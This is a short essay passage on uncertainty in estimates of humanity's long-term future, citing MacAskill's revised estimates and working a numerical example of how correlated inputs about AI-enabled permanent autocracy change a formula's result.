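In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, below 1% of the best achievable. According to Forethought, he raised this to nearly 10% after meeting new arguments about how people with different values could trade with one another, then lowered it to between 5 and 10%. A change of that size in three years, by someone who studies the question full time, is a good reason to distrust precise estimates from anyone.

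The numbers in the formula also depend on one another. Suppose there is an even chance that AI will allow rulers to make their power permanent. If it does, the chance of capture is 60%, no autocracy ever liberalises, and a closed future is worse than an open one by 0.5. If it does not, nobody captures the democracy, autocracies liberalise 20% of the time, and the gap is only 0.1. The averages are the same as in the original example: a 30% chance of capture, a 10% chance of liberalisation and a gap of 0.3. The formula gives 0.18 for these averages, but calculating the two cases separately gives 0.20 and 0.08, which average 0.14. Most of that comes from the case in which AI makes power permanent, where the democratic winner is more likely than not to become a dictatorship.
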